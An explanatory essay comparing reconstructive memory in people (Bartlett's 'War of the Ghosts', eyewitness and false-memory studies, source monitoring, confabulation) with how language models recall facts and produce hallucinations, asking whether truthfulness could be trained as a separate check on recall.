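# Whether truthfulness can be added to a system that reconstructs what it recalls

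## Reconstructive recall in people and in language models

Reconstructive recall means rebuilding a memory or fact from partial traces and general knowledge instead of reading out a stored copy. The idea comes from psychology, where Frederic Bartlett's 1932 book *Remembering* made it famous. It also roughly describes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compute each answer instead of looking it up in a file of sentences. But the results seem to differ. People get most of what they freely report right, whereas language models often state inventions in the same tone as facts. Whether a model could be trained to have whatever keeps people mostly truthful depends on how each kind of recall works.

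### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

Bartlett began his experiments at Cambridge in 1913, when the best-known work on memory used lists of nonsense syllables. He thought such lists left out what matters most in remembering, such as meaning and earlier experience. His most famous test used a Native American folk tale instead. Wagoner (2015) recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that Bartlett wanted to see what educated English readers would do with a story that had no obvious rational order.

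In the tale, two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and a party of warriors in a canoe invites them to make war on the people upstream. One objects that he has no arrows and that his relatives do not know where he is, but the other goes. During the fight the warriors say he is wounded, but he feels nothing and concludes that they are ghosts. He returns home and tells his story. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

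Bartlett's participants read this twice at normal speed. They wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, and again after longer and longer gaps, in one case ten years later. They rarely reproduced it exactly. The seal hunt became "fishing" and the canoes became "boats". Participants left out the excuse about the arrows, and they garbled the place names Egulac and Kalama before dropping them too. They also added explanations where the story has none. The black thing became the dying man's breath or, for at least one reader, his soul. Another reader, puzzled by a wounded man who felt nothing, decided that "Ghosts must be a class, or clan name", and then found the story easier to follow. A sample retelling in DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* has several such changes. Two men from "Edulac" go fishing, one of them declines the adventure because of "family ties", and the ghosts are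 now the enemy.

Two details in Wagoner's account matter for truthfulness. Readers made some substitutions, including the fishing, without noticing. And when a reader first offered an interpretation only as a comment, it often replaced the original in the next retelling. The reader's own inference had become part of the remembered story. Psychologists call this a failure of source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered item came from.

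Bartlett explained the changes by what he called a schema, an active organisation of a person's past experience. Readers connect new material to what they already know and drop or reshape what does not fit. He concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction" and "hardly ever really exact". Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that this overstates his own evidence. He had picked a strange story because strange material changes most, and his theory implies that material which fits a schema well should survive largely intact. His book also reports that a woman remembered two of the tale's proper names after ten years, and that a Swazi herdsman could give exact details of past cattle sales. A reconstructed memory can therefore be accurate, but how often it is accurate is a separate question.

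Bartlett's basic result holds up. Earlier attempts to repeat it had failed, but *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (Bergman and Roediger, 1999) followed the original procedure closely, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that the distorted share of what they recalled grew with the delay. In Bartlett's second method, each person retells the previous person's version, which can reduce accuracy more than time alone. In *Bartlett revisited*, an experiment with word lists, correct recall stayed level when the same person repeated the list and fell markedly when the list passed from one person to the next.

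### How a language model comes to state a fact

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Developers usually measure the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.

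A model might be trained on the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Honolulu", with the last word treated as one token. If the model gives "Honolulu" a probability of 0.7, the penalty is about 0.36. If it gives "Honolulu" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The penalty depends only on the text, so if the text had said "Chicago", the same procedure would have pushed the weights towards "Chicago". This stage of training therefore favours true statements only to the extent that the texts are true.

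The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If asked where Obama was born, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were a quiz sheet. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, typically by training it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. The finished model's parametric memory is what it can produce from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine.

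Nobody wrote an entry for Obama into those weights, so researchers have had to work out how "Honolulu" emerges. The account that most later work starts from comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who traced about 1,200 correct completions in each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Inside such a model every token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates it by addition:

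$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token *i* after layer *ℓ*. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate the process with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". It has three steps:

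1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the token "Obama", mainly the MLPs add a mass of associated material to the vector, which might include the presidency, Hawaii and Chicago. This happens without regard to the rest of the sentence, because a token's vector can draw only on what stands before it.
2. Attention carries information forward to the last token, "of", where the prediction forms. What the sentence is about (a city of birth) arrives there first, and the material on Obama follows in somewhat later layers.
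3. Upper layers extract the one attribute that fits, and "Honolulu" gets the highest probability.

In the original account attention does most of the extracting too, so that the second and third steps partly overlap.

The evidence for these steps comes from experiments that disrupt them. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. When they switched off the early MLPs in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words that they could read from the subject's vector fell by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Just before extraction, the right attribute ranked on average about 1,000th among the words readable from the subject's vector, so the last step has to select it from many others. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions,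 so many facts are recalled some other way.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which facts have something close to a single location. The weights leading out of a "Michael Jordan" feature encode facts about him, so those facts join the computation whenever the feature is active. Recall in real models is more spread out. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that could still produce a given fact in two models with 8 billion parameters each. They fed the other layers data about a different person and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. A typical fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and in over 80% of cases a second, deeper route also worked. It is unclear whether the models use these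 backup routes in normal operation.

The components that contribute most to recall also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar pattern in GPT models, but in models built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still treat the three steps as the standard account, refined by evidence that several mechanisms add their outputs together. All of this work concerns simple facts in fairly small models, so it gives only a rough account of how larger systems recall and may be a poor guide to how they answer harder questions.

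Language models most closely resemble Bartlett's account of recall in how they add partial contributions together. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) supply facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and promote many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject. Few of these contributions could determine the answer alone, and the right word gets the highest total because both kinds of head promote it. For the Obama prompt, some heads would promote things connected with Obama and others would promote cities, so the wrong answer "Chicago" would get support from both kinds, as "Honolulu" would.

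### Wrong answers, honest and otherwise

Obama made his career in Chicago, and his name stands next to the city's in a great many texts. A model can therefore complete the prompt with "Chicago", and Cheang and colleagues argue that it gets there by much the same internal route as it would to a true answer. (They give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a true completion. In fact he taught there, and took his degrees in New York and at Harvard. People evidently make errors of association too.)

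A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Some researchers also apply the word to output that strays from a source document, whether or not the output is true. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, object to the word because a human hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Like some earlier writers, they prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a person reports without any intent to deceive. Doctors see it mostly in patients with brain damage or dementia, who are often confident of what they say. Confabulation is the better comparison here because it places the fault in recall, but "hallucination" is the word in general use, and the choice of word matters little.

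The phrase "without intent to deceive" points to a distinction that the philosopher Bernard Williams drew in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) between two virtues of truth. Accuracy is the care a person takes to acquire true beliefs, and Sincerity is the disposition to say what one actually believes. A person can have one without the other. Someone who believes that Obama was born in Chicago, and tells a friend so, is sincere but wrong. If the same person whispers "Honolulu" to a rival to make them lose a quiz, that person is lying, even though the answer is correct.

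Lowercase "accuracy" means the share of reported statements that are true. Honesty, which corresponds to Williams's Sincerity, means reporting what one believes to be true, including one's doubts, whether or not one is right. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, which requires both honesty and some ability to tell what is true. Calibration is how well a speaker's confidence matches results. If it is good, statements made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

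Applying this to a model takes care, because it is debatable whether a model believes anything. If some internal state reliably favours "Honolulu" while the output reads "Chicago", the output at least conflicts with something in the model and so could be dishonest. If every internal state favours "Chicago", the model is like the friend who is sincerely wrong, and making it more honest would not help.

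### Memory without episodes

The comparison between people and models has one large weakness. Bartlett's readers were remembering an episode, so they could in principle recall reading the story as well as the story itself. People can use memories of such episodes in reality monitoring, the branch of source monitoring that separates what one perceived from what one imagined. A model's parametric memory comes mostly from text. Training adjusts the weights slightly on each of thousands of pages about Obama, for example, but does not record the occasion on which the model processed each page.

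General knowledge is the closer human parallel. Most people who know that Obama was born in Honolulu could not say where they learned it. Psychologists call this source amnesia, and Berberette and colleagues see a counterpart in language models. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source. The model gave a description, then cited and summarised a paper that does not exist. A person might not know where the knowledge came from either, but would be more likely to say so.

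The weakness is limited, because a model can draw on a document in its prompt while it answers, much as a person can look back at a page. But it directly affects whether human truthfulness can carry over to parametric memory. If people stay mostly truthful by checking the traces that episodes leave behind, a model may lack the material for such a check, or may need training that supplies it.

On one broad view, honesty is a separate check or trait, with one process producing a candidate answer and another judging whether to trust and report it. A model could then acquire the second process without any change in how it recalls. On the other view, the two cannot be separated, because true and false answers come from the same associations by the same steps, so a model can become more truthful only if the process that generates its answers changes.

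## How accurate human memory is

For most of its history, memory research measured quantity, such as how many syllables from a list a person could repeat. Koriat et al. (2000) describe a newer line of work that treats a memory as a description of the past and measures how well it matches what happened. A witness who reports three true things about a robbery and forgets everything else scores low on quantity but perfectly on accuracy. The claim that most of what people freely report is correct concerns only accuracy.

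### A guided tour and a mask fitting

Personal memories are hard to check because usually nobody recorded what happened. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, avoided this problem by testing memory of events whose contents they already knew. One was a 30-minute audio-guided tour of art and other objects at Baycrest, a centre for brain research and the care of older people, which participants recalled two days later. The other was a respiratory mask fitting, a scripted procedure that the hospital required of its employees, which participants recalled after at least a month. Diamond (2021), in *How accurate is our memory?*, gives the longest delay as two years, while Baycrest gives it as three.

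The 74 participants, younger and older adults, described the event in as much detail as they could, without leading questions. The researchers then split each account into single details, such as an action, a sight or a position, and compared every verifiable one with what had happened.

Between 93% and 95% of the verifiable details people gave about the tour were correct. Diamond also reports that 76% of participants made at least one error, but this is consistent with high accuracy because people gave more than 50 details on average (Neuroskeptic, 2020, *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*). Someone who gets 94% of 50 verifiable details right still makes three mistakes.

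People forgot most of the tour. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust, in Scientific American's *Our Memory Is Even Better Than Experts Thought*, puts average recall at 15% or 22% of what happened, and Baycrest puts the best result at about 25%. Older participants and those with longer delays recalled less, but what they did recall was just as accurate. Schacter's *Memory Sins in Applied Settings* (2022) divides memory's faults into sins of omission, such as forgetting, and sins of commission, in which a memory is present but wrong or unwanted. Diamond's participants committed many sins of omission but few of commission. However, older adults were less likely than younger ones to remember the order of events correctly.

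Memory researchers had expected lower accuracy. Given a description of the method, 68 psychologists who specialise in memory predicted a median accuracy of 40%. A wider group of about 400 academics did no better. Diamond suspects that decades of experiments on distortion have led the field to overcorrect. Rust adds that researchers who want to know how memory works naturally study how it fails, which tells them little about how often it fails.

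The 93–95% figure also has limits. Both events were fairly novel, nobody gave the participants false information, and they had few similar events to confuse with the one they were recalling. The mask fitting also followed a script, so someone who knows how such fittings usually go could reconstruct some details correctly without remembering them, and the scoring would count those details as accurate. Counting them is appropriate here because this report is about whether reconstructions can be true, but it means the figure does not measure how much of the original experience survived.

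### Words nobody said and signs nobody saw

The best-known laboratory test of false recall uses lists of words. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995 from earlier work by James Deese, and psychologists call it the DRM test after the three of them. The experimenter reads out words closely associated with "sleep", such as "bed", "dream" and "night", but never "sleep" itself. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students heard 12-word lists and wrote down the words they remembered immediately after each one. Although they were told not to guess, they wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. In a second experiment with a larger set of lists, the rate was 55%. On a later recognition test, students accepted the missing words about as often as words they had really heard.

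*Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* (Lentoor, 2023) describes two leading explanations for why people remember seeing a word such as "sleep" on a list that did not include it. They may keep the gist of the list and lose the exact words, or the list may bring "sleep" to mind and they then misjudge where the word came from.

The 40% is the share of lists that produced the error, and each list offered only one chance of it. The same students correctly recalled about 65% of the words they had heard, or nearly eight per list. So roughly 95% of the words they wrote down were right, even though the experimenters had chosen the lists to mislead them. That is close to the result for the guided tour. Much of the apparent conflict between the two literatures comes from differences in what researchers count.

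People remember even less accurately when they are given misleading information after the event. In a 1978 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed each student colour slides of a car stopping at either a stop sign or a yield sign. They later asked a question that mentioned a sign in passing, and for half the students it was the wrong sign. The students then had to choose which of two slides they had seen. Of those whose question named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

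The question may not have changed anyone's memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that many students might never have noticed the sign and might have taken the experimenter's word for it. In their own experiments, participants chose between the original item and a new one, without the suggested item as an option. Misled participants did about as well as everyone else. Suggestion alters what people report, but it may leave more of the original memory intact than the 41% implies.

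Researchers still design such tests in much the same way. In *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, a 2026 experiment, participants saw pictures of eight events and then read 50 sentences about each, which they believed came from another eyewitness. Nobody warned them that the sentences might contradict the pictures.

### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell went further in 1995 and tried to implant a memory of a whole event. They gave 24 adults four short stories about their own childhood, supposedly all from an older relative. Three were true. In the fourth, which the researchers had made up, the participant got lost in a shopping mall. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the stories in two interviews. By the end, six of the 24 reported at least a partial memory of getting lost.

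Lawyers have cited this small study in many trials, including Harvey Weinstein's, to cast doubt on accusers' memories. *Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated it in Ireland with 123 participants, after excluding 63 other people whose relative thought they might really have got lost as a child. The invented story included local details from each participant's relative, such as the name of a shop, and an elderly woman who came to the rescue. Interviewers were friendly but pressed for more detail, and suggested that a memory might come back with more thought. Coders judged that 15% of participants had a full or partial false memory after the written stage, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second.

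Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, rechecked the transcripts for six core details, including the crying, the elderly woman and getting lost. Participants whom the coders had credited with a false memory explicitly recalled about one and a half of the six on average. Getting lost was missing from 20% of the "full" false memories and 58% of the "partial" ones. About half the accounts also contained something that may have happened, such as getting lost in a different shop. When Andrews and Brewin excluded those accounts, required a minimum of core details and took account of whether participants themselves said they remembered, the false memory rate fell to 4%, according to Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*

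The same 123 people can therefore yield very different rates:

| What counts | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| By their own account, they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 66% |
| Coders judged that they had a full or partial memory | 35% |
| They said that they remembered the event | 14% |
| Coders judged that they had a full memory | 8% |
| They met Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

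In *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), Kimberley Wade and colleagues object to the lowest figure. They argue that if memory is reconstructive, a false memory should contain remnants of true ones, along with general knowledge and speculation. The objection is fair. Someone who moves a real fright from one shop to another and adds an elderly woman has done what Bartlett's readers did with the canoes, and a rule that excludes such cases will undercount false memories. Even so, the 35% is not a count of people who vividly remember an event that never took place. The coding was also inconsistent in both the replication and the reanalysis. Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement between coders fell as low as 0.60 in the first and 0.49 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8.

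Participants themselves had doubts about the invented event. Those whom coders judged to have a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, against 6.1 for their true memories. They were also less willing to testify to it in court (3.5 against 6.7). When the interviewer told all the participants that one of the four stories was fake, 85% identified it, compared with 25% expected by chance. The test was easy because they only had to pick the least convincing story. Still, most of them had some sign that this memory was different, and they used it once they had a reason to.

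Stronger suggestion produces higher rates of false memory. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, an earlier review of such experiments, Brewin and Andrews found that the share of participants who reported any recollection, however vague, ranged from 12% to 93%, averaging 46% in studies that had people picture the event and 27% in those that did not. In one experiment, a real school photograph raised false recall of a prank on a teacher from 46% to 78%. Brewin and Andrews concluded that perhaps 15% of people or fewer are susceptible to false childhood memories. In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) replied that the figure is higher and that no experiment can set an upper limit, because false memories become richer and more common with each interview. The Irish results support their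 claim about repeated interviews.

### John Dean's testimony

One famous set of memory errors occurred outside any experiment. In June 1973, the White House lawyer John Dean told a Senate committee that President Nixon had been part of the cover-up of the Watergate break-in. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of conversations in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. It then emerged that Nixon had been taping his conversations. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two of the meetings.

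One meeting took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. According to Dean, Nixon began by saying that his chief of staff had kept him posted on Dean's work, that Dean had done a good job, and that he was pleased the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the men behind the break-in. Dean remembered answering that he could not take the credit. Neisser found almost none of this in the exchange Dean was describing. Nixon did praise him, but later in the conversation and in other words. Dean remembered much more accurately the meeting of 21 March 1973, when he gave Nixon a prepared report warning of a cancer on the presidency. But he wrongly placed Nixon's remarks about a million dollars in hush money at a meeting eight days earlier.

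Neisser thought that Dean had even the gist of the September meeting wrong, though people often retell the case as one of right gist and wrong detail. Dean was right about the situation behind the conversation, because Nixon did know about the cover-up and did approve of Dean's part in it. Neisser argued that Dean had merged many similar conversations into one representative scene, and that vanity had contributed, since the scene gave Dean the praise he would have liked to hear. Dean appears to have been honest throughout, even though his account of what Nixon said that afternoon was largely false.

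Dean's errors are hard to reconcile with the results for the guided tour, since he wrote the statement himself, without leading questions, and was under oath. But he was recalling one meeting out of a long series, whereas Diamond's participants had taken a single unusual tour. Neuroskeptic reports the researchers' caution that everyday events may be easier to confuse, and Dean's meetings with Nixon were events of that kind. Dean was also reporting speech more than sights and actions, and he had prepared by working through newspaper cuttings, which could have added details to his account.

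### Malleable, but how reliable?

*Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* (Brewin, Andrews and Mickes, 2020) argues that psychologists should return to the older view that memory is malleable but essentially reliable. It rejects three claims that had displaced this view: that false childhood memories are easy to implant, that the public naively thinks of memory as a video camera, and that people's confidence in a memory is a poor indicator of its accuracy.

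The claim that people think memory works like a video camera matters least here, and it looks weak. It rested largely on answers to one survey question. *Don't believe everything psychologists tell you about memory*, published in The Conversation, reports a newer survey in which people were much more likely to agree with the opposite statement, that memory is *not* like a video camera.

Confidence matters more, because a person who can tell good memories from bad ones can choose which to report. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, Wixted, Mickes and Fisher compare eyewitnesses with DNA evidence. A DNA test can give a weak result, such as a partial profile that one person in four would match. People don't call DNA testing unreliable for that reason, because the result comes with a statement of how weak it is. They argue that a witness's confidence likewise indicates how strong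 an identification is. They cite a review of 15 mock-crime studies in which witnesses tried to pick the culprit from a line-up. Highly confident identifications of the suspect were very accurate, and hesitant ones were much less so. A field study with the Houston police gave similar results.

In this argument, "reliable" means something close to "well calibrated". A witness who is often wrong still counts as reliable if they say "I'm not sure" on those occasions.

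Their claim also covers only the first test of a memory, done with a proper procedure and before anything has contaminated the memory. Mistaken identifications played a part in about 70% of the 350 American convictions that DNA evidence had overturned by 2017. Wixted and colleagues maintain that most of those witnesses gave reliable evidence when police first tested their memory. The American Psychological Association is more pessimistic. It has told courts about research in which as many as 40% of witnesses who identified someone were wrong but said they were 90% to 100% confident.

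In *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018), Wade, Nash and Lindsay accept much of the argument but doubt that clean conditions are normal. They write that nobody knows how often police interviews depart from good practice, and that witnesses may pick up false information before any interview begins. The same doubt applies to the guided tour. It shows how accurate memory can be without interference from other people, but people usually do interfere, by talking over shared events and unintentionally asking leading questions.

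In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (2019), Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson showed 22 students a one-minute film of a stabbing and asked open questions about it, such as what one of the men was wearing. The students gave 790 correct answers and 253 incorrect ones, so about 76% were correct. They were less confident in their wrong answers, which also contained more long pauses and more hedges such as "I think" and "maybe".

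That 76% is well below the 93–95% for the tour, although nobody tried to mislead the students. This is probably because the interviewer chose the topics, so the students could no longer keep to what they remembered best. Rust describes a more extreme case. People walked a set route through a city wearing a helmet camera, and the next day they judged whether video clips came from their own walk or from someone else's walk along the same route. They were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy can also fall with time when the tester sets the questions. People's answers on verifiable facts about the attacks of 11 September 2001 were 88% correct after a week and 77% correct after a year. These studies used different events and different scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable. But they all suggest that people are less accurate when they can't choose what to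 report, which explains how memory can look excellent in one laboratory and poor in another.

### Where the accuracy could come from

Diamond's participants left out at least three quarters of the tour, and the published results do not show why any particular detail is missing. They had presumably forgotten some details permanently, and they may have recalled others but left them out because they doubted them.

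If people had forgotten most of the details they left out, their accuracy comes mainly from accurate memories, because what survives is nearly always true and they can report whatever comes to mind without much risk. The steady accuracy over months and years fits this well, since people recalled less as time passed but did not start inventing details to fill the gaps. It would also fit if people checked what they recalled and held more back as their memories faded. The low clarity ratings in the mall study and the hedges in the stabbing interviews show that people have some sense of which memories are weak, but not that they routinely use it to decide what to report.

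The freedom to stay silent must matter too, because people do much worse when someone else picks the questions. But it cannot be enough by itself, because it helps only people who can tell when their memory may be wrong. Roediger and McDermott's students were free to leave "sleep", a word they had not heard, off their lists and were told not to guess, but they often wrote it down anyway.

These explanations lead to different remedies for a language model. If human accuracy rests on good memory traces, a model would need better training material or a better way of storing facts, and a check added afterwards would achieve little. Letting the model say "I don't know" would be easier, but without any sign of its own errors, it would have no basis for deciding when to say it.

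## The case for truthfulness as a separate check on recall

In the early 1970s the psychologists Marcia Johnson and John Bransford read people short stories, including one about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace just in time. Listeners were later likely to say they had heard that the spy burned the document, although that was not in the story. The fireplace may have been unlit, and the spy may have wanted to hide the document. In *Reality Monitoring*, a column about the research that followed, Johnson explains that the result was troubling because people add things in this way whenever they make sense of a story, so something must keep memory from becoming "a dysfunctional land of fabrication".

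Johnson argued that people judge their memories as well as produce them. She and Carol Raye published the first account of this judgement in 1981 and called it reality monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the account to every kind of source, so it also covers someone who can't remember which friend told them a joke.

This work is the best precedent for treating truthfulness as a separate check. In its strongest form, the view is that recall mixes what happened with what is merely plausible, and must, because the same process lets people follow a story or plan a journey. Truthfulness comes from a further judgement, which has its own evidence and standards and can fail on its own. A person could then become more truthful without remembering anything differently. The human evidence supports this view only if the judgement can fail, and improve, while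 recall stays much the same.

### How people infer where a memory came from

One might expect each memory to carry a label such as "dream" or "newspaper". The source monitoring framework starts from the claim that memories usually have no such labels, so people have to infer the source. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*, describe how. Their examples include a person who wonders whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it, and the steps in that case might go as follows:

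1. The morning's events leave features in memory. If the person took the pill, these may include perceptual detail (the taste, the cold glass), context (the kitchen, the news on the radio), meaning and emotion. If they only thought about it, there may be traces of their own mental effort, such as making a plan to take it after breakfast.
2. When the question comes up later, some of these features return to mind and others don't.
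3. The person compares the features with what memories of each kind are usually like. Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining.
4. The person settles on the source that fits best, if it fits well enough. How good the fit must be depends on the person's goals and on the cost of a mistake.

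People also judge where a memory came from by the features it has or lacks. If it has no details of who, when or where, they may think it is general knowledge or their own inference.

People usually make these judgements quickly and without deliberation. They can also judge more slowly, by looking for more information and reasoning about it. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but might reject the memory after remembering that Frank was out of town that day. People do more of this slow checking when an error would have serious consequences.

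The theory predicts that people will confuse two sources more often when those sources leave similar features in memory. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested this with 45 people and familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants received either the whole pair or only "Laurel and", in which case they had to supply "Hardy". They heard some pairs through headphones and read others on a screen, then either said the pair aloud or thought it silently. In the test, they got the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it or never met the pair.

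Participants were worse at judging the source of pairs they had heard through headphones, presumably because a word in one's inner voice resembles a heard word more than a printed one. But overall they recognised those pairs as old about as well. Saying the pair aloud improved both source judgement and recognition.

Participants also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. Psychologists call this an externalisation bias, and many other experiments have found it. Garrison and colleagues mention two possible reasons. People may accept too little perceptual detail as proof that something came from outside, or they may assume they would remember thinking of a word themselves, and so attribute it to someone else when they recall no effort. In both explanations, the fault lies in the standard of judgement, which a person could in principle change.

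### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how such a judgement can work and how it goes wrong. Suppose vivid visual detail is present in 80% of a person's memories of things they saw and in 20% of their memories of things they imagined, and that they have equally many memories of each kind. If a memory is vivid, the odds that they saw the thing are

$$\frac{P(\text{vivid} \mid \text{perceived})}{P(\text{vivid} \mid \text{imagined})} = \frac{0.80}{0.20} = 4,$$

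or 4 to 1. Out of 100 memories of each kind, 100 would be vivid, and 80 of those would be real.

Now suppose the person imagines the same things again and again, so that half of the imagined memories become vivid. The odds fall to 0.80/0.50, or 1.6 to 1. Of the 130 vivid memories, 80 are now real, so someone who trusts every vivid memory is right only 62% of the time. This may partly explain why, in Brewin and Andrews's review, more people reported false childhood memories in studies that had them picture the event.

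Vividness has become a weaker clue, and nobody who relies on it alone can beat 1.6 to 1. If the person doesn't know this and still treats a vivid memory as a 4 to 1 bet, they are also overconfident. A warning could correct the overconfidence without making vividness informative again.

To do better, the person needs another feature. Suppose they remember making an effort to picture the thing in 60% of imagined cases, and wrongly seem to remember doing so in 10% of perceived cases. A vivid memory with no trace of effort then favours "perceived" by a further 0.90/0.40, or 2.25 to 1. If the two features are independent, the odds multiply to 3.6 to 1, which is nearly as good as before. The slower kind of source judgement can help because it gives the person time to look for a second feature.

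Garrison and colleagues describe the judgement as either a weighted combination of features or a comparison with similar past memories, though nobody thinks that people do the arithmetic consciously.

### Failures of the check in the brain

If the check is a separate process, it should happen at a different time or place from recall, and in some people only one of the two should have failed. The evidence on timing fits, because people forced to answer at a signal in experiments can tell old items from new ones sooner than they can tell seen items from imagined ones.

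The location of brain activity partly fits the idea of a separate check. Turner, Simons and colleagues (2008), in *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, scanned 16 people who had read clues such as "A farm animal: C" and had either seen the word "cow" or thought of it themselves. They later had to say whether they had seen or imagined each word, or which of two lists it came from. Areas at the front of the brain and towards the sides were active for both questions. Areas at the front near the midline were active only when people judged the source of words they had imagined. People also showed less activity in a region further back near the midline when they mistook an imagined word for one they had seen.

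A scan can show that a brain region is active during a judgement, but not that the judgement depends on it. Patients with frontal lobe damage provide better evidence on that point. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch, who called confabulation "honest lying", described one such patient, known as HW, in 1989. HW had been married for more than 30 years but told an interviewer it had been about four months. He also said he had four children, the eldest aged 32. When the interviewer asked how he had managed that in four months, he said the children were adopted. He agreed this sounded a little strange but still believed it.

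Moscovitch explained such cases by distinguishing two kinds of retrieval. Associative retrieval is automatic and brings up whatever is linked to a cue. Strategic retrieval depends on the frontal lobes to direct the search and test what it turns up. On this account, HW's associations still worked, since he could recall his children's names and ages. Although he was honest, he gave an answer that contradicted them because he lacked a working test of what came to mind.

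HW's case separates checking from recall less cleanly than it first appears to. Patients who confabulate usually have poor memories as well. Moscovitch's strategic retrieval also includes the search for a memory, which happens before there is anything to check. HW also noticed that his story was odd but did not act on it, so the check may have parts that can fail separately.

Schizophrenia provides a second kind of case. Patients often have trouble telling their own thoughts or words from those of others, even when they recognise the items normally. Many researchers think some patients hear voices because they mistake their own inner speech for someone else's. Perret, Lavallé and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations*, gave 35 patients who heard voices daily a list of 16 words, half of which they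 heard and half of which they imagined hearing. The researchers then measured the paracingulate sulcus, a fold near the midline of the frontal lobes whose length varies widely between people. Patients with a longer fold on the right side judged the source of the words more accurately (a correlation of 0.43) and made relatively fewer errors in which they judged an imagined word as heard. The length of the fold was not significantly correlated with how well they remembered the words (0.14).

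That is the pattern a separate check predicts, but in 35 people chance could easily produce a gap between 0.43 and 0.14. The explanation of hallucinations is also incomplete. In *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017) looked for the same weakness in healthy people prone to hallucinations. They found none in either of two experiments, one on reality monitoring with 47 people and one with 124 people on telling apart different things a person had generated. People with normal source judgement can evidently still have unusual experiences.

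Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, discusses patients whose symptoms suggest the same thing. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone they know. A common explanation is that the patient recognises the face but has lost the emotional response that normally goes with it. Some patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes have also lost that bodily response to familiar faces, but do not believe in impostors. The delusion therefore seems to require both a strange experience and a failure to evaluate it properly.

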